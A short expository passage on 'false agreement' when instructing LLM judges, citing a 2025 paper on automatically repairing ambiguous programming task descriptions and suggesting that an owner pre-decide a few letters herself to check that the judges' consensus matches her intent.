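Programmers have a partial remedy for false agreement. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes a system that rewrites a programming task until a model keeps producing programs that do the same thing. Where the task includes examples of correct inputs and outputs, the system also checks that the programs get those right. The owner could make a similar check by deciding a few letters herself before she starts and not showing the judges her answers. If all five judges then say that Tom should congratulate Nadia, but the owner had decided otherwise,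 her new instruction is clear but doesn't say what she meant, and she needs to write a different one.
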